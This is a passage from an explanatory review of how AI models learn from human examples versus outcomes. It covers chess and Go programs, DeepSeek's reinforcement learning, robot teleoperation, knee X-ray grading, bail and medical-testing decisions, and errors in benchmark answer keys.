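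If the mistakes are personal, a model trained on one player's games will keep that player's habitual errors even near temperature zero, because they are the most common choices in its data, while a model trained on thousands of players will lose most of them. Training on more games from the same person won't remove these errors. In this study, it made the model imitate the player more accurately, and the personal models matched 55.0% of moves for people with 5,000 games and 58.0% for people with 40,000.

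### Comparing errors position by position

The most direct way to learn what a model inherits from the people it imitates is to compare its errors with theirs in the same positions. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* comes closest to this, because it pairs human and model moves in each of its 329,000 positions. But it compares only how many centipawns the moves lose, and a model could lose exactly as many as people do while making entirely different mistakes.

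Tang and colleagues measured how much probability Maia-2 assigned to the blunders people had actually played, and found that it was usually more than the original Maia had assigned. This shows progress in predicting human errors, but it doesn't show how often the model blunders where people wouldn't, or whether its probability for each wrong move matches how often people play it.

None of these studies makes the full comparison, but the data for it exist. Researchers could take endgame positions that occur thousands of times on Lichess and use a tablebase to mark every wrong move. They could then train a model on games by half the players and count how often the other half chose each wrong move. The model's probabilities at temperature 1 should match these frequencies, and any large difference would mean that the model had failed to copy the players.

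They would then check the model's most probable move in each ending. Suppose that move gave up a win in 8 of 100 endings. If most people had chosen the same wrong move in six of those endings, the model probably learned those six errors from human games. The other two errors would be the model's own, since most people played something else in those positions.

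## Human examples compared with results as the training target

Comparing a model's errors with people's can suggest where the errors came from. Another way to find out is to train the same kind of network without human moves, using self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from who wins.

### One network design trained in two ways

DeepMind, Google's AI lab, made this comparison in the board game Go. Its program AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play, and in 2016 one version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started with random moves.

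They also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, using games from KGS, an online Go server. They then tested both networks on games between professionals.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won | 0.207 | 0.177 |

A network that rated every position as even would have an error of 0.25 in predicting the winner.

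Both networks played with the help of a search through possible future moves. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the human-trained network leveled off at a rating of about 3500. After 36 hours, the self-play network overtook the 3739-rated version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0 in a match.

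The better predictor was the weaker player because a prediction counts as correct whenever it matches the professional's move, even if the move was a mistake. If the self-play network prefers a better move, its prediction score falls. Silver (2016) gives a similar reason for adding self-play to the original AlphaGo, which was to train the network to win games instead of predicting moves accurately. Predicting the winner is a different matter, since a professional's mistake doesn't change who won. There the self-play network did better, though it had never seen a human game. (One sentence in the manuscript states the opposite, but its own figures and *Neural Networks for Chess* agree on this.)

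Several moves are often equally good, so a mismatch between a network's move and a professional's does not necessarily mean the professional erred. Even the human-trained network failed to predict 45.7% of professionals' moves. A larger self-play network that trained for 40 days matched 51.3% of professionals' moves, more than the smaller self-play network did.

The KGS games were also played by amateurs, so the human-trained network may have been weak partly because the players it imitated were weak. Training it on professional games would have been a fairer test of what human examples can do.

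### A demonstrator that improves

AlphaGo Zero also learns by copying moves, but it copies the results of its own search. For each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations, guided by the network's move probabilities, p, and its estimate of who will win, v. The program then counts how often it explored each move and converts the counts into a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favor stronger moves than p does. When the game ends, the result z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training reduces

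(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The part with the logarithm is the cross-entropy penalty from behavioral cloning. Silver and colleagues used the same formula for the human-trained network, setting π to 1 for the move the person played and 0 for all others, and giving the part about the winner a hundredth of the weight.

The main difference is therefore the demonstrator. Human games don't change during training, while the search improves along with the network, so each round gives the network better moves to copy. Game results matter because they train v, which the search uses to judge continuations.

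AlphaGo Zero trained without human examples, so it had to discover for itself what Go players already knew. It found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play. After 47 hours it was most often playing one of them, the "3-3 invasion", but it later switched to a new variation. Imitation training would not have pushed a model sampled at low temperature to make that switch. But AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly late to learn ladders, a capturing sequence that people learn as beginners.

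Search remained important after training. The final network was rated 5185 with search and 3055 when it played its most probable move without search.

Starting from human games might leave lasting errors even if the model later trains by self-play. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began with human examples, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. However, Master also used hand-designed board features, so the match doesn't show whether the human examples made it weaker. Testing this would require training two programs that differed only in how they started.

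### Scores and chosen moves

Human game records have another disadvantage as training data, which is that they show only the move the player chose. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much this matters. They took positions from Lichess games, labeled them with Stockfish 16, and trained networks of nine million parameters on three different targets:

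- **Move scores:** the network predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each legal move, then plays the move with the highest prediction.
- **Position scores:** the network predicts the chance of winning from a position, then plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
- **Chosen moves:** the network predicts which move Stockfish rates best. This is behavioral cloning with an engine as the demonstrator.

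The table gives ratings relative to behavioral cloning. Every position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games provide far more move scores than position scores or chosen moves. Ruoss and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million examples of each kind.

| Target | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples | Chess puzzles solved, same games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move scores | +492 | +252 | 83.3% |
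| Position scores | +257 | +264 | 77.5% |
| Chosen moves | 0 | 0 | 65.7% |

The two kinds of score worked about equally well with equal numbers of examples. A rating lead of 264 points predicts an average score of about 0.82 per game against the network that learned from chosen moves.

Ruoss and colleagues think this is mainly because a chosen move carries less information. If three moves have winning chances of 48%, 53% and 62%, the cloning network learns only that the last one is best. The label would be the same if the other two had chances of 61% or 5%. They suspect that training on the engine's preferences over all the moves would largely close the gap, but they didn't test this.

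Part of the gap may instead come from how the networks choose a move. The networks trained on scores evaluate every legal move separately, which takes about 30 times as much computation as picking a move directly and amounts to looking one move ahead. The same study's results for AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess and other games, give some support for this explanation. AlphaZero learns move probabilities from its search, much as AlphaGo Zero does, so its training already includes preferences over all the moves. Yet without search it was rated 1777 when it played its most probable move and 1992 when it compared the value of every move.

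Stockfish generated all three targets, so the experiment measures the effect of the target's form but not of human error. It does suggest that a model would learn inefficiently from even flawless human experts if it saw only their moves.

Training on scores can also limit a model. If Stockfish misjudges a position, a network trained on its scores learns the error. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating of 2299 in a tournament where the Stockfish version that labeled its data reached 2711. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a model much better than its source.

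### The 2895 rating

The study is best known for the rating of 2895 that its largest network earned in fast games against people on Lichess, without searching through future moves. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level. The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299.

An online post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, questioned the higher figure. That figure was based on about 150 games (174 in the published paper) against people who had sought out a bot to play and may not be typical players. The post also estimated that Lichess ratings are 200 to 300 points higher than official ones. In some winning positions, Stockfish finished the game for the network.

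One of the researchers replied that the bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in fast games and had lost only two of 365 games against people. The post's author accepted this and added a correction. Six games against one grandmaster are limited evidence, but together with the rating they make it plausible that the bot plays fast games at grandmaster strength, at least against humans. Chess masters who reviewed the network's games found that it often played moves that weren't objectively best but gave opponents difficult problems. Other programs could exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than people could.

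Stockfish had to finish some of the network's games because of a flaw in the training target. Ruoss and colleagues had counted every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so training gave the network no reason to prefer a faster one. In one game, a smaller version played a mate in five when a mate in three was available. The players in the smothered-mate experiment also chose a slower mate, but they did so out of habit, whereas the network had learned from scores that treated both moves as equal.

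### Language models trained on checkable answers

Some tasks for language models have clear results that a program can check. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or run code to test whether it works. Reinforcement learning uses these results as rewards. The model tries a task, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, without human worked solutions. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the two rewards it used, one for a correct answer and one for marking off the reasoning from the final answer. The training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards:

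advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a question, four of them are correct, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. This calculation doesn't depend on how a person would have solved the problem. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

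According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), this training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain that they deliberately left human worked solutions out of R1-Zero's training because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would keep the model from exploring better ones. The result is consistent with this view, but R1-Zero depended more on human work than AlphaGo Zero did, because it started from a model already trained to predict large amounts of text, including mathematics, much of it written by people.

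R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, since neither reward discouraged this. For the released model, R1, the company brought back examples, which gave the model qualities that a check of the final answer couldn't measure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes four stages of training. The developers first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. They then applied reinforcement learning, taking care to keep the language consistent. The third stage was another round of imitation, which included writing and other tasks besides reasoning. The last was more reinforcement learning to make the model helpful and harmless.

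### Imitation and reinforcement from the same starting model

R1-Zero's scores don't show how well the same model would have done by imitating good solutions. Several later experiments compared the two methods directly.

*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) used tasks that involve finding the best explanation for some evidence. One copy of a model learned by imitating fixed written explanations, and another learned by reinforcement on the same pool of tasks. Reinforcement did better on every held-out task for a model with four billion parameters, and on nine of 11 for one with seven billion. However, the explanations used for imitation were synthetic, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

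*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) varied the quality of the examples used to train models that work through problems over a series of image frames. Imitating flawed demonstrations helped little. Reinforcement learning, which used only the model's own attempts, usually matched or beat imitating optimal demonstrations. On word problems, the larger model, with 130 million parameters, scored 84.6% with reinforcement learning and 39.0% with imitation of optimal demonstrations.

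Reinforcement removed unnecessary detours that the model had learned from some of the initial demonstrations, much like unlearning a longer checkmate in chess. But it didn't always make the solutions shorter. On arithmetic expressions, the larger model's average rose from 3.36 frames to 4.01, as it took smaller steps and made fewer errors in each.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar recovery in models that had first imitated deliberately corrupted solutions.

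Imitation may also transfer poorly to new problems. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that reinforcement worked better than imitation for translating legal texts, and it also reviews earlier comparisons. In one, on a card game and a navigation task, models trained by imitation tended to memorize their examples, while those trained by reinforcement handled unfamiliar cases better. In another, on medical questions, models trained by reinforcement scored eight percentage points higher than those trained by imitation on questions unlike those in training.

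The human examples behind these results may have been correct. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a person's solution may be too brief, or too unlike the model's own way of working, for the model to learn from. For example, a correct proof that skips five steps can be a poor demonstration, because the model may copy its style without being able to solve the next problem.

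Imitation can still work better than training on results when the demonstrator is much stronger than the learner. DeepSeek trained small models to copy the reasoning of R1, which had itself learned from results, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* reports that they did better than small models trained directly by reinforcement. A small model rarely solves a hard problem by itself, so it has few successes to learn from.

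Developers often use both human examples and results as training targets. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call imitation of long worked solutions a crucial foundation for reasoning models. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) favors imitation followed by reinforcement learning over methods that mix the two.

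### Whether reinforcement adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or only make it more likely to use those it already has. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the models they started from when each had one attempt, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts.

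A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, it solves about 10. With 50 attempts, it solves more than 99 on average, because the chance of failing every time is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. After reinforcement, the model always solves 70 of the problems and never solves the other 30, so its score rises from about 10 to 70 with one attempt but falls from more than 99 to 70 with 50.

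Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly favored solutions the original model could already produce, while copying a stronger model could add new ones. Their finding describes the models they tested in 2025 and isn't a limit on reinforcement learning itself. AlphaGo Zero, for example, started from random moves, so its training had no human skill to bring out.

Reinforcement can remove errors that low temperature can't, even if it only changes how often a model uses each solution. In the invented trap positions, most experts chose the same wrong move, so an imitator near temperature zero always plays it. Reinforcement can correct this shared error by making the best move more likely each time it earns a reward, provided the model sometimes tries that move and the reward identifies it as correct.

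### Arguments over human data

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the general case against relying on human data in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that developers are running out of high-quality human data, and that it can't contain discoveries people haven't yet made. Imitation also passes on mistaken assumptions, so a model that had learned to reason from people 300 years ago might explain everything with Newton's mechanics. They also object to human ratings made without seeing an action's consequences, because a model trained on them can't discover that an action the rater undervalues works better. They want models to learn from the measured consequences of their actions instead.

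AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that training without human examples can remove a cap on performance. But in Go, a program can easily play millions of games, and the rules determine who won. The essay's example from mathematics, DeepMind's AlphaProof, still started with about 100,000 human-made proofs before generating about 100 million more and learning from a proof checker.

Even imperfect human examples can make exploration practical. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, with two options at each. Random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. A model that has learned from imperfect experts to get each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in eight attempts, which produces enough successes to reinforce.

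Every attempt on a physical robot takes time and equipment. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add in *Physical AI* that a failure may break something or leave the robot unable to continue.

Some methods use examples to get started and then try to do without them. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes an algorithm that compares its performance with the demonstrator's. It follows the demonstrator where that seems useful and otherwise relies on its own experience. It achieved up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learning method that used no demonstrations, and it could surpass imperfect experts.

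That algorithm needs a reward to measure its improvement. In the exploration method of Zhao and colleagues, the learner receives a bonus, in place of the true reward, for reaching situations where a model trained on the demonstrations wrongly predicts what will happen next. The researchers acknowledge that such bonuses may encourage something the demonstrations never implied. The learner can reach an unfamiliar situation by making progress or by failing in an unusual way.

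The other main argument for examples is that many aims are hard to turn into a score. Gao and colleagues imagine a robot that must find a cup, wash it and put it away. It could make all the right movements and leave the cup dirty, so a reward would need to measure cleanliness. A careful person's demonstration includes that aim without anyone having to define it. R1 learned to make its reasoning readable from examples for much the same reason.

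Demonstrations don't separate aims from habits. A person's chess games alone don't show whether castling helps to win or is just something people like to do. A score based on results can separate the two but may leave out part of the aim, as it did when Ruoss and colleagues counted all forced mates as equal. Using both examples and scores makes sense when the score covers most of what people want and examples can supply the rest. Where results are slow or disputed, as in medicine and the courts, training has to rely more on examples.

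### Tasks that people can't demonstrate

Sometimes people know what they want but can't perform the task well enough to provide examples. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, studied three such tasks, in which an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled a two-armed robot. The tasks were to move a plate of small tomatoes without spilling any, to pass a marker from one hand to the other and stand it upright, and to pour wine into a glass.

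Operators failed almost every time, though they could immediately say what had gone wrong, such as the plate tilting too far. The researchers therefore used a coding agent, an AI system that writes and revises programs, to write constraints on the operator's commands. For example, if the operator moves one arm higher than the other while carrying the plate, the program limits the difference in height. After each set of ten attempts, the agent examined the recordings and revised the constraints.

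In the marker task, the first version made the robot too slow to respond. Once the agent fixed this, nine of the next ten attempts got the marker upright, but it fell over as the gripper let go or pulled away. The agent then added a separate release stage, in which the gripper stays still while it opens and then moves slowly upward.

The researchers also trained a model to control the robot by copying the commands left after filtering. The table shows success rates over ten attempts.

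| | Tomato plate | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Operator with constraints written by an expert | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Operator with the agent's constraints | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Trained model without constraints | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Trained model with the agent's constraints | 70% | 60% | 60% |

With only ten attempts per task, luck could have affected the results considerably. Song and colleagues also chose the best of three versions of the agent's constraints based on these same attempts, so its success rate is probably somewhat higher than it would be in a new test. But across the three tasks, operators succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts with the agent's constraints, 14 with the expert's, and only one without any.

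The model was trained on failed attempts as well as successful ones. With constraints active, it succeeded slightly more often than a version trained only on successes, perhaps because it had more data. A model trained on the operators' unconstrained attempts never succeeded without constraints, and with them its success rate was only 20% on the plate and marker tasks and 0% on the wine task. The constraints therefore helped both to collect better examples and to catch the model's errors afterward.

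## Expert judgment outside games, checked against outcomes and facts

Outside games, researchers can find some of experts' errors by comparing their decisions with what happened afterward, or their answers with established facts, but they have no engine that can grade each decision. In one study of bail decisions, researchers also trained a model to copy the experts and compared it with them.

### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

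Many medical models learn from clinicians' labels, such as a diagnosis for each X-ray. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* warns that this treats the clinicians' assessment as the truth and limits the models to clinicians' current performance. As an alternative, it cites Pierson and colleagues (2021), who trained a model to predict the pain that patients reported rather than the grades that radiologists gave their X-rays.

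Radiologists usually rate knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which measures the damage visible on an X-ray. Its creators developed it decades ago in white British populations. In the American data that Pierson and colleagues used, Black patients reported much more knee pain than other patients, and most of the gap remained among patients with the same grade. The extra pain might have come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the X-rays might have contained signs of damage that the grades missed.

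The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients, pairing each image with the patient's pain score for that knee. They tested it on X-rays from 1,295 other patients. The network's predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. The network had a larger advantage in explaining the gaps in pain between groups. The table shows how much of each gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for severity using either the grades or the network's predictions.

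| Gap in reported pain | Radiologists' grades | Network trained on pain |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Lower-income patients and others | 16% | 32% |
| Patients without a college degree and others | 8% | 30% |

*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* describes the racial disparity as eliminated, but more than half of it remained.

The network's predictions were also better than the grades among patients of the same race, so it can't have relied only on detecting race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. The researchers couldn't determine what else it had found in the images. They did find that a network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse sets accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

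If a model trained on the grades copied radiologists perfectly, its scores would, like theirs, account for only 9% of the racial gap. Combining many radiologists' opinions would remove some random error, but neither that nor more graded X-rays would recover what the scale leaves out. Imitating the grades therefore limits what the model can learn. It also distorts what the model learns, because the grades understate the painful damage in some groups more than in others.

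This could affect treatment, since patients with higher grades are more likely to get knee replacements. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that made knees eligible for surgery if they had both severe pain and severe damage. Using the network instead of the grades to measure damage raised the eligible share of Black patients' knees from 11% to 22%. The simulation doesn't show whether surgery would have helped these patients.

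### Outcomes that experts' decisions hide

Every patient in the knee study reported their pain, whatever the radiologist thought. In many other fields, the expert's decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

At a bail hearing, held soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013.

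The judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

The judges may have made these apparent errors because they were reluctant to jail people, even though they knew the risk. We also can't check what the jailed defendants would have done if released. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the experts' own decisions determine which cases have observable outcomes.

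Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the records. A judge meets them in court, releases 60 and jails 40. Six of the 60 miss a court date. The judge may have noticed real warning signs in the 40 who were jailed, or may have reacted to something irrelevant, such as their clothes.

| What the judge reacted to | Released defendants who miss court | Jailed defendants who would have missed court | Total if the judge had released everyone |
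|---|---|---|---|
| Real warning signs | 6 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 26 of 100 |
| Irrelevant details | 6 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 10 of 100 |

The court's records would be the same in both cases. A model trained on them would predict a 10% risk for each of the 100 defendants. If the judge had noticed real warning signs, releasing everyone based on that prediction would lead to 26 missed court dates instead of the predicted 10. So a model trained on outcomes still depends partly on the experts' decisions, because those decisions determined which outcomes it could learn from.

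A more lenient judge can help tell the two cases apart. Suppose this judge hears 100 similar cases and releases the same kinds of people as the first judge, plus 20 more. If 16 of the 80 people released miss court, the additional 20 account for 10 of them (a 50% rate), and the first judge was right to worry about that group. If only eight miss court, the additional 20 account for two and were no riskier than the rest. But the outcomes for the 20 people whom both judges would jail remain unknown.

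### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Kleinberg and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because a defendant's judge depended on who was working that day, which made the assignment close to random. They divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group's release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower.

If the second group had ranked defendants by risk as the model did, the additional people it jailed would all have come from the riskiest 12%. Only a third did. The rest were people the model rated as less risky, including some it rated as low risk. A difference in risk tolerance alone can't explain this, because a judge who was only stricter would jail the riskiest of the remaining defendants first.

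The researchers then had the model choose which of the defendants released by the most lenient judges to jail. These defendants' outcomes were known because they had all been free, so the comparison required no guesses about jailed defendants. The second group of judges had reduced missed court dates by 9.9% by jailing an additional 6.6% of all defendants. The model could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an additional 2.8%, or a 20.1% reduction by jailing as many as the judges did.

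The model probably did not benefit from the most lenient judges being unusually good at spotting risky people in court. If they had been, the people they released would have been safer than people with similar records whom other judges released. But when Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants released by the lenient judges, it accurately predicted how often those released by stricter judges would miss court.

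The study's best-known results come from a simulation in which the model makes every decision. The journal version, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), reports that this could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates. Here the researchers did have to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, based on the behavior of released defendants with similar records.

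To see how much this mattered, they also made the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The reductions then fell to about 14% and 18.5%. Much of the benefit remained because it came from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released and whose outcomes were known.

### A model trained to copy the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a judge would release each defendant. This is behavioral cloning, so the model was not trained on who missed court. The researchers then ranked defendants by the predicted probability that a judge would jail them, and simulated jailing those with the highest probability first.

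The model that imitated the judges outperformed them. It matched their 9.9% reduction in missed court dates by jailing an additional 4.7% of defendants, compared with the judges' 6.6%. When it jailed as many defendants as the judges did, it reduced missed court dates by 13.4%. Models that each learned from a single judge also outperformed the judges, so combining the opinions of many judges can't be the whole explanation. Individual judges' decisions seem to vary from case to case for reasons that don't help predict risk, such as the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance. Ranking defendants by the model's predictions removes this variation, much as low temperature does in a chess model.

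The copy lacked information that judges see in court but the records leave out. If that information had helped the judges overall, the copy should have done worse than they did. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the information acted more as noise than as useful evidence.

But overall, the copy achieved only about half the improvement of the model trained on outcomes. Shared errors could account for much of the remaining gap. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes one such error that Kleinberg and colleagues found. Judges were too willing to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model that copied the judges would learn to give the current charge too much weight. Judges who rely on the same few facts are likely to make the same mistakes, and the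 review cites an experiment in which a rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants.

### How strong the evidence against judges is

The main objection is that judges may know things the data don't record. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates that ignore this possibility can be badly biased. The objection applies most directly to the 24.7% and 41.9% figures, which rely on guesses about jailed defendants.

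Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, reanalyzed the same cases in a way that gave judges more benefit of the doubt. Using a method from Rambachan (2024), *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, they tested whether any private information could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. Suppose half the people a judge releases from one group miss court, and the same judge jails people from another group in which at most 30% would have missed court. If the judge has no other reason to treat the groups differently, no private information can justify both decisions.

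By this standard, at least 20% of the 25 busiest judges made systematic mistakes. They reacted too little to differences in risk, and their clearest mistakes involved the highest- and lowest-risk defendants. For defendants in the middle, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate predictions. The other judges may have made mistakes too, but the test can identify only errors that no private information could explain.

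The result still depends on an assumption about what judges care about. Rambachan and Ludwig let judges' preferences vary with a defendant's race and with either age or whether the charge was a felony, but not with facts missing from the data. For example, caring for a sick parent might make a defendant more likely to miss court and a judge more reluctant to order jail. If the judge released the defendant out of compassion, the test could wrongly classify the decision as a prediction error.

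Some judges seem to use additional information well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. *Man and machine* reports that some of the 62 judges did improve on it. These judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though such an address was a poor guide to risk.

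An algorithm that outperforms judges in a simulation may not improve their decisions when they use it. In the first randomized field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. *Man and machine* reports that their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see the recommendations. Another analysis found that this tool made more errors than the judges did by themselves, so the trial provides little evidence about what a better model could do.

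### Testing for heart attack

Selective labels also complicate the study of medical tests, because a test can only find blocked arteries in patients whom a doctor chose to test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict risk from information available at the visit, then looked for patients whose predicted risk didn't match the doctor's decision.

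Those patients fell into two groups, and the researchers needed a different outcome measure for each. For low-risk patients whom doctors had tested, they checked whether the test led to useful treatment, and it rarely did. For high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, they checked what happened after the visit. Many had serious heart problems, and some died.

The doctors might have had good reasons not to test those patients, for example that they were too frail for treatment. The researchers therefore compared patients across hospital shifts, because some shifts test more patients than others, much as some judges release more defendants. High-risk patients who arrived during a shift that tested more did better afterward, while low-risk patients gained little.

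So doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Payment for each test might explain the overtesting but not the undertesting. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. A model trained on doctors' testing decisions would learn the same preference for typical cases. Making it recommend more or fewer tests overall would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

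### Popular misconceptions in written text

Language models learn from text by people who are often wrong about the same things. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the term "imitative falsehood" in *TruthfulQA* (2021) for a false answer that a model gives because it is likely in the training text. For example, many people write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that has learned to predict such text well will repeat the claim.

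TruthfulQA tested language models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception or false belief. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones from the same family, although larger models did better on most other tasks. A larger model was more likely to have learned the misconception and to connect it to the question, whereas a smaller one might give a vague or irrelevant answer that contained nothing false.

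To test whether the wording of the questions had confused the larger models, the researchers wrote ordinary trivia questions in a similar form, and the larger models did better on these than the smaller ones. For part of the original test, the researchers had selected questions that GPT-3, then one of the strongest models, tended to get wrong, so it would probably have scored higher on a random selection of misconceptions.

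Despite the 2021 result, models can grow without becoming less truthful. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model did slightly better on this test than its predecessor after learning only to predict text, and further training on human feedback improved its score much more. That training can teach a model to give the answer a careful person would approve of instead of the one people most often write. Scores for current models are harder to interpret because the questions and answers have been public for years and may have been in the training data.

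### Wrong answers in expert-written tests

Experts also write the test answer keys that researchers usually treat as the reference, and those keys can be wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) checked questions from a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contained an error. Among the virology questions they examined, 57% had errors. Some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, while others were unclear or had more than one correct answer. The reviewers traced questions to their original sources where possible and otherwise consulted other reliable references.

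Errors can be more common in harder tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by specialists in many fields. In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. An AI research tool first searched the literature, and human experts then reviewed a sample of the questions. The exam's organizers later had experts review a similar set and estimated about 18%. The two estimates differ partly because specialists can disagree about what the literature shows.

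The organizers probably made errors more common by keeping questions that leading AI models had failed to answer correctly, since a model can also "fail" because the official answer is wrong. In an invented example, experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers. If the models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions and never match a wrong answer, the organizers would keep 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, raising the error rate from 5% to 21%.

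Such a test would mark a model's correct answer wrong wherever the question writer's answer was mistaken. A model trained on the same answers would learn the errors too.

### What outcomes can't replace

An outcome is a useful reference only if it measures what the expert was trying to achieve. The researchers chose bail because New York law limited judges to one narrow question. In sentencing, judges also consider punishment and deterrence, so an algorithm that predicted reoffending better than a judge wouldn't necessarily choose better sentences.

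Even in the bail study, judges might have cared about more than missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their model would also reduce arrests for violent crime, and that they could keep the jail's racial makeup unchanged while losing almost none of the benefit. But they could check only the aims they had thought of and had data for.

Some recorded outcomes are poor measures of what researchers want to study. Researchers often use a new arrest as a sign of a new crime, but *Man and machine* points out that many crimes go unreported and that arrests depend partly on police resources. A model trained on arrests could therefore learn where the police are most active. Records of missed court dates are more reliable because they don't depend on the police in this way.

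*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that one hospital used to identify patients who needed extra care. The algorithm used health costs as a measure of need. Black patients had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Relying on a recorded outcome made this algorithm less fair, whereas in the knee study, replacing the experts' grades with something patients reported made the scores fairer.

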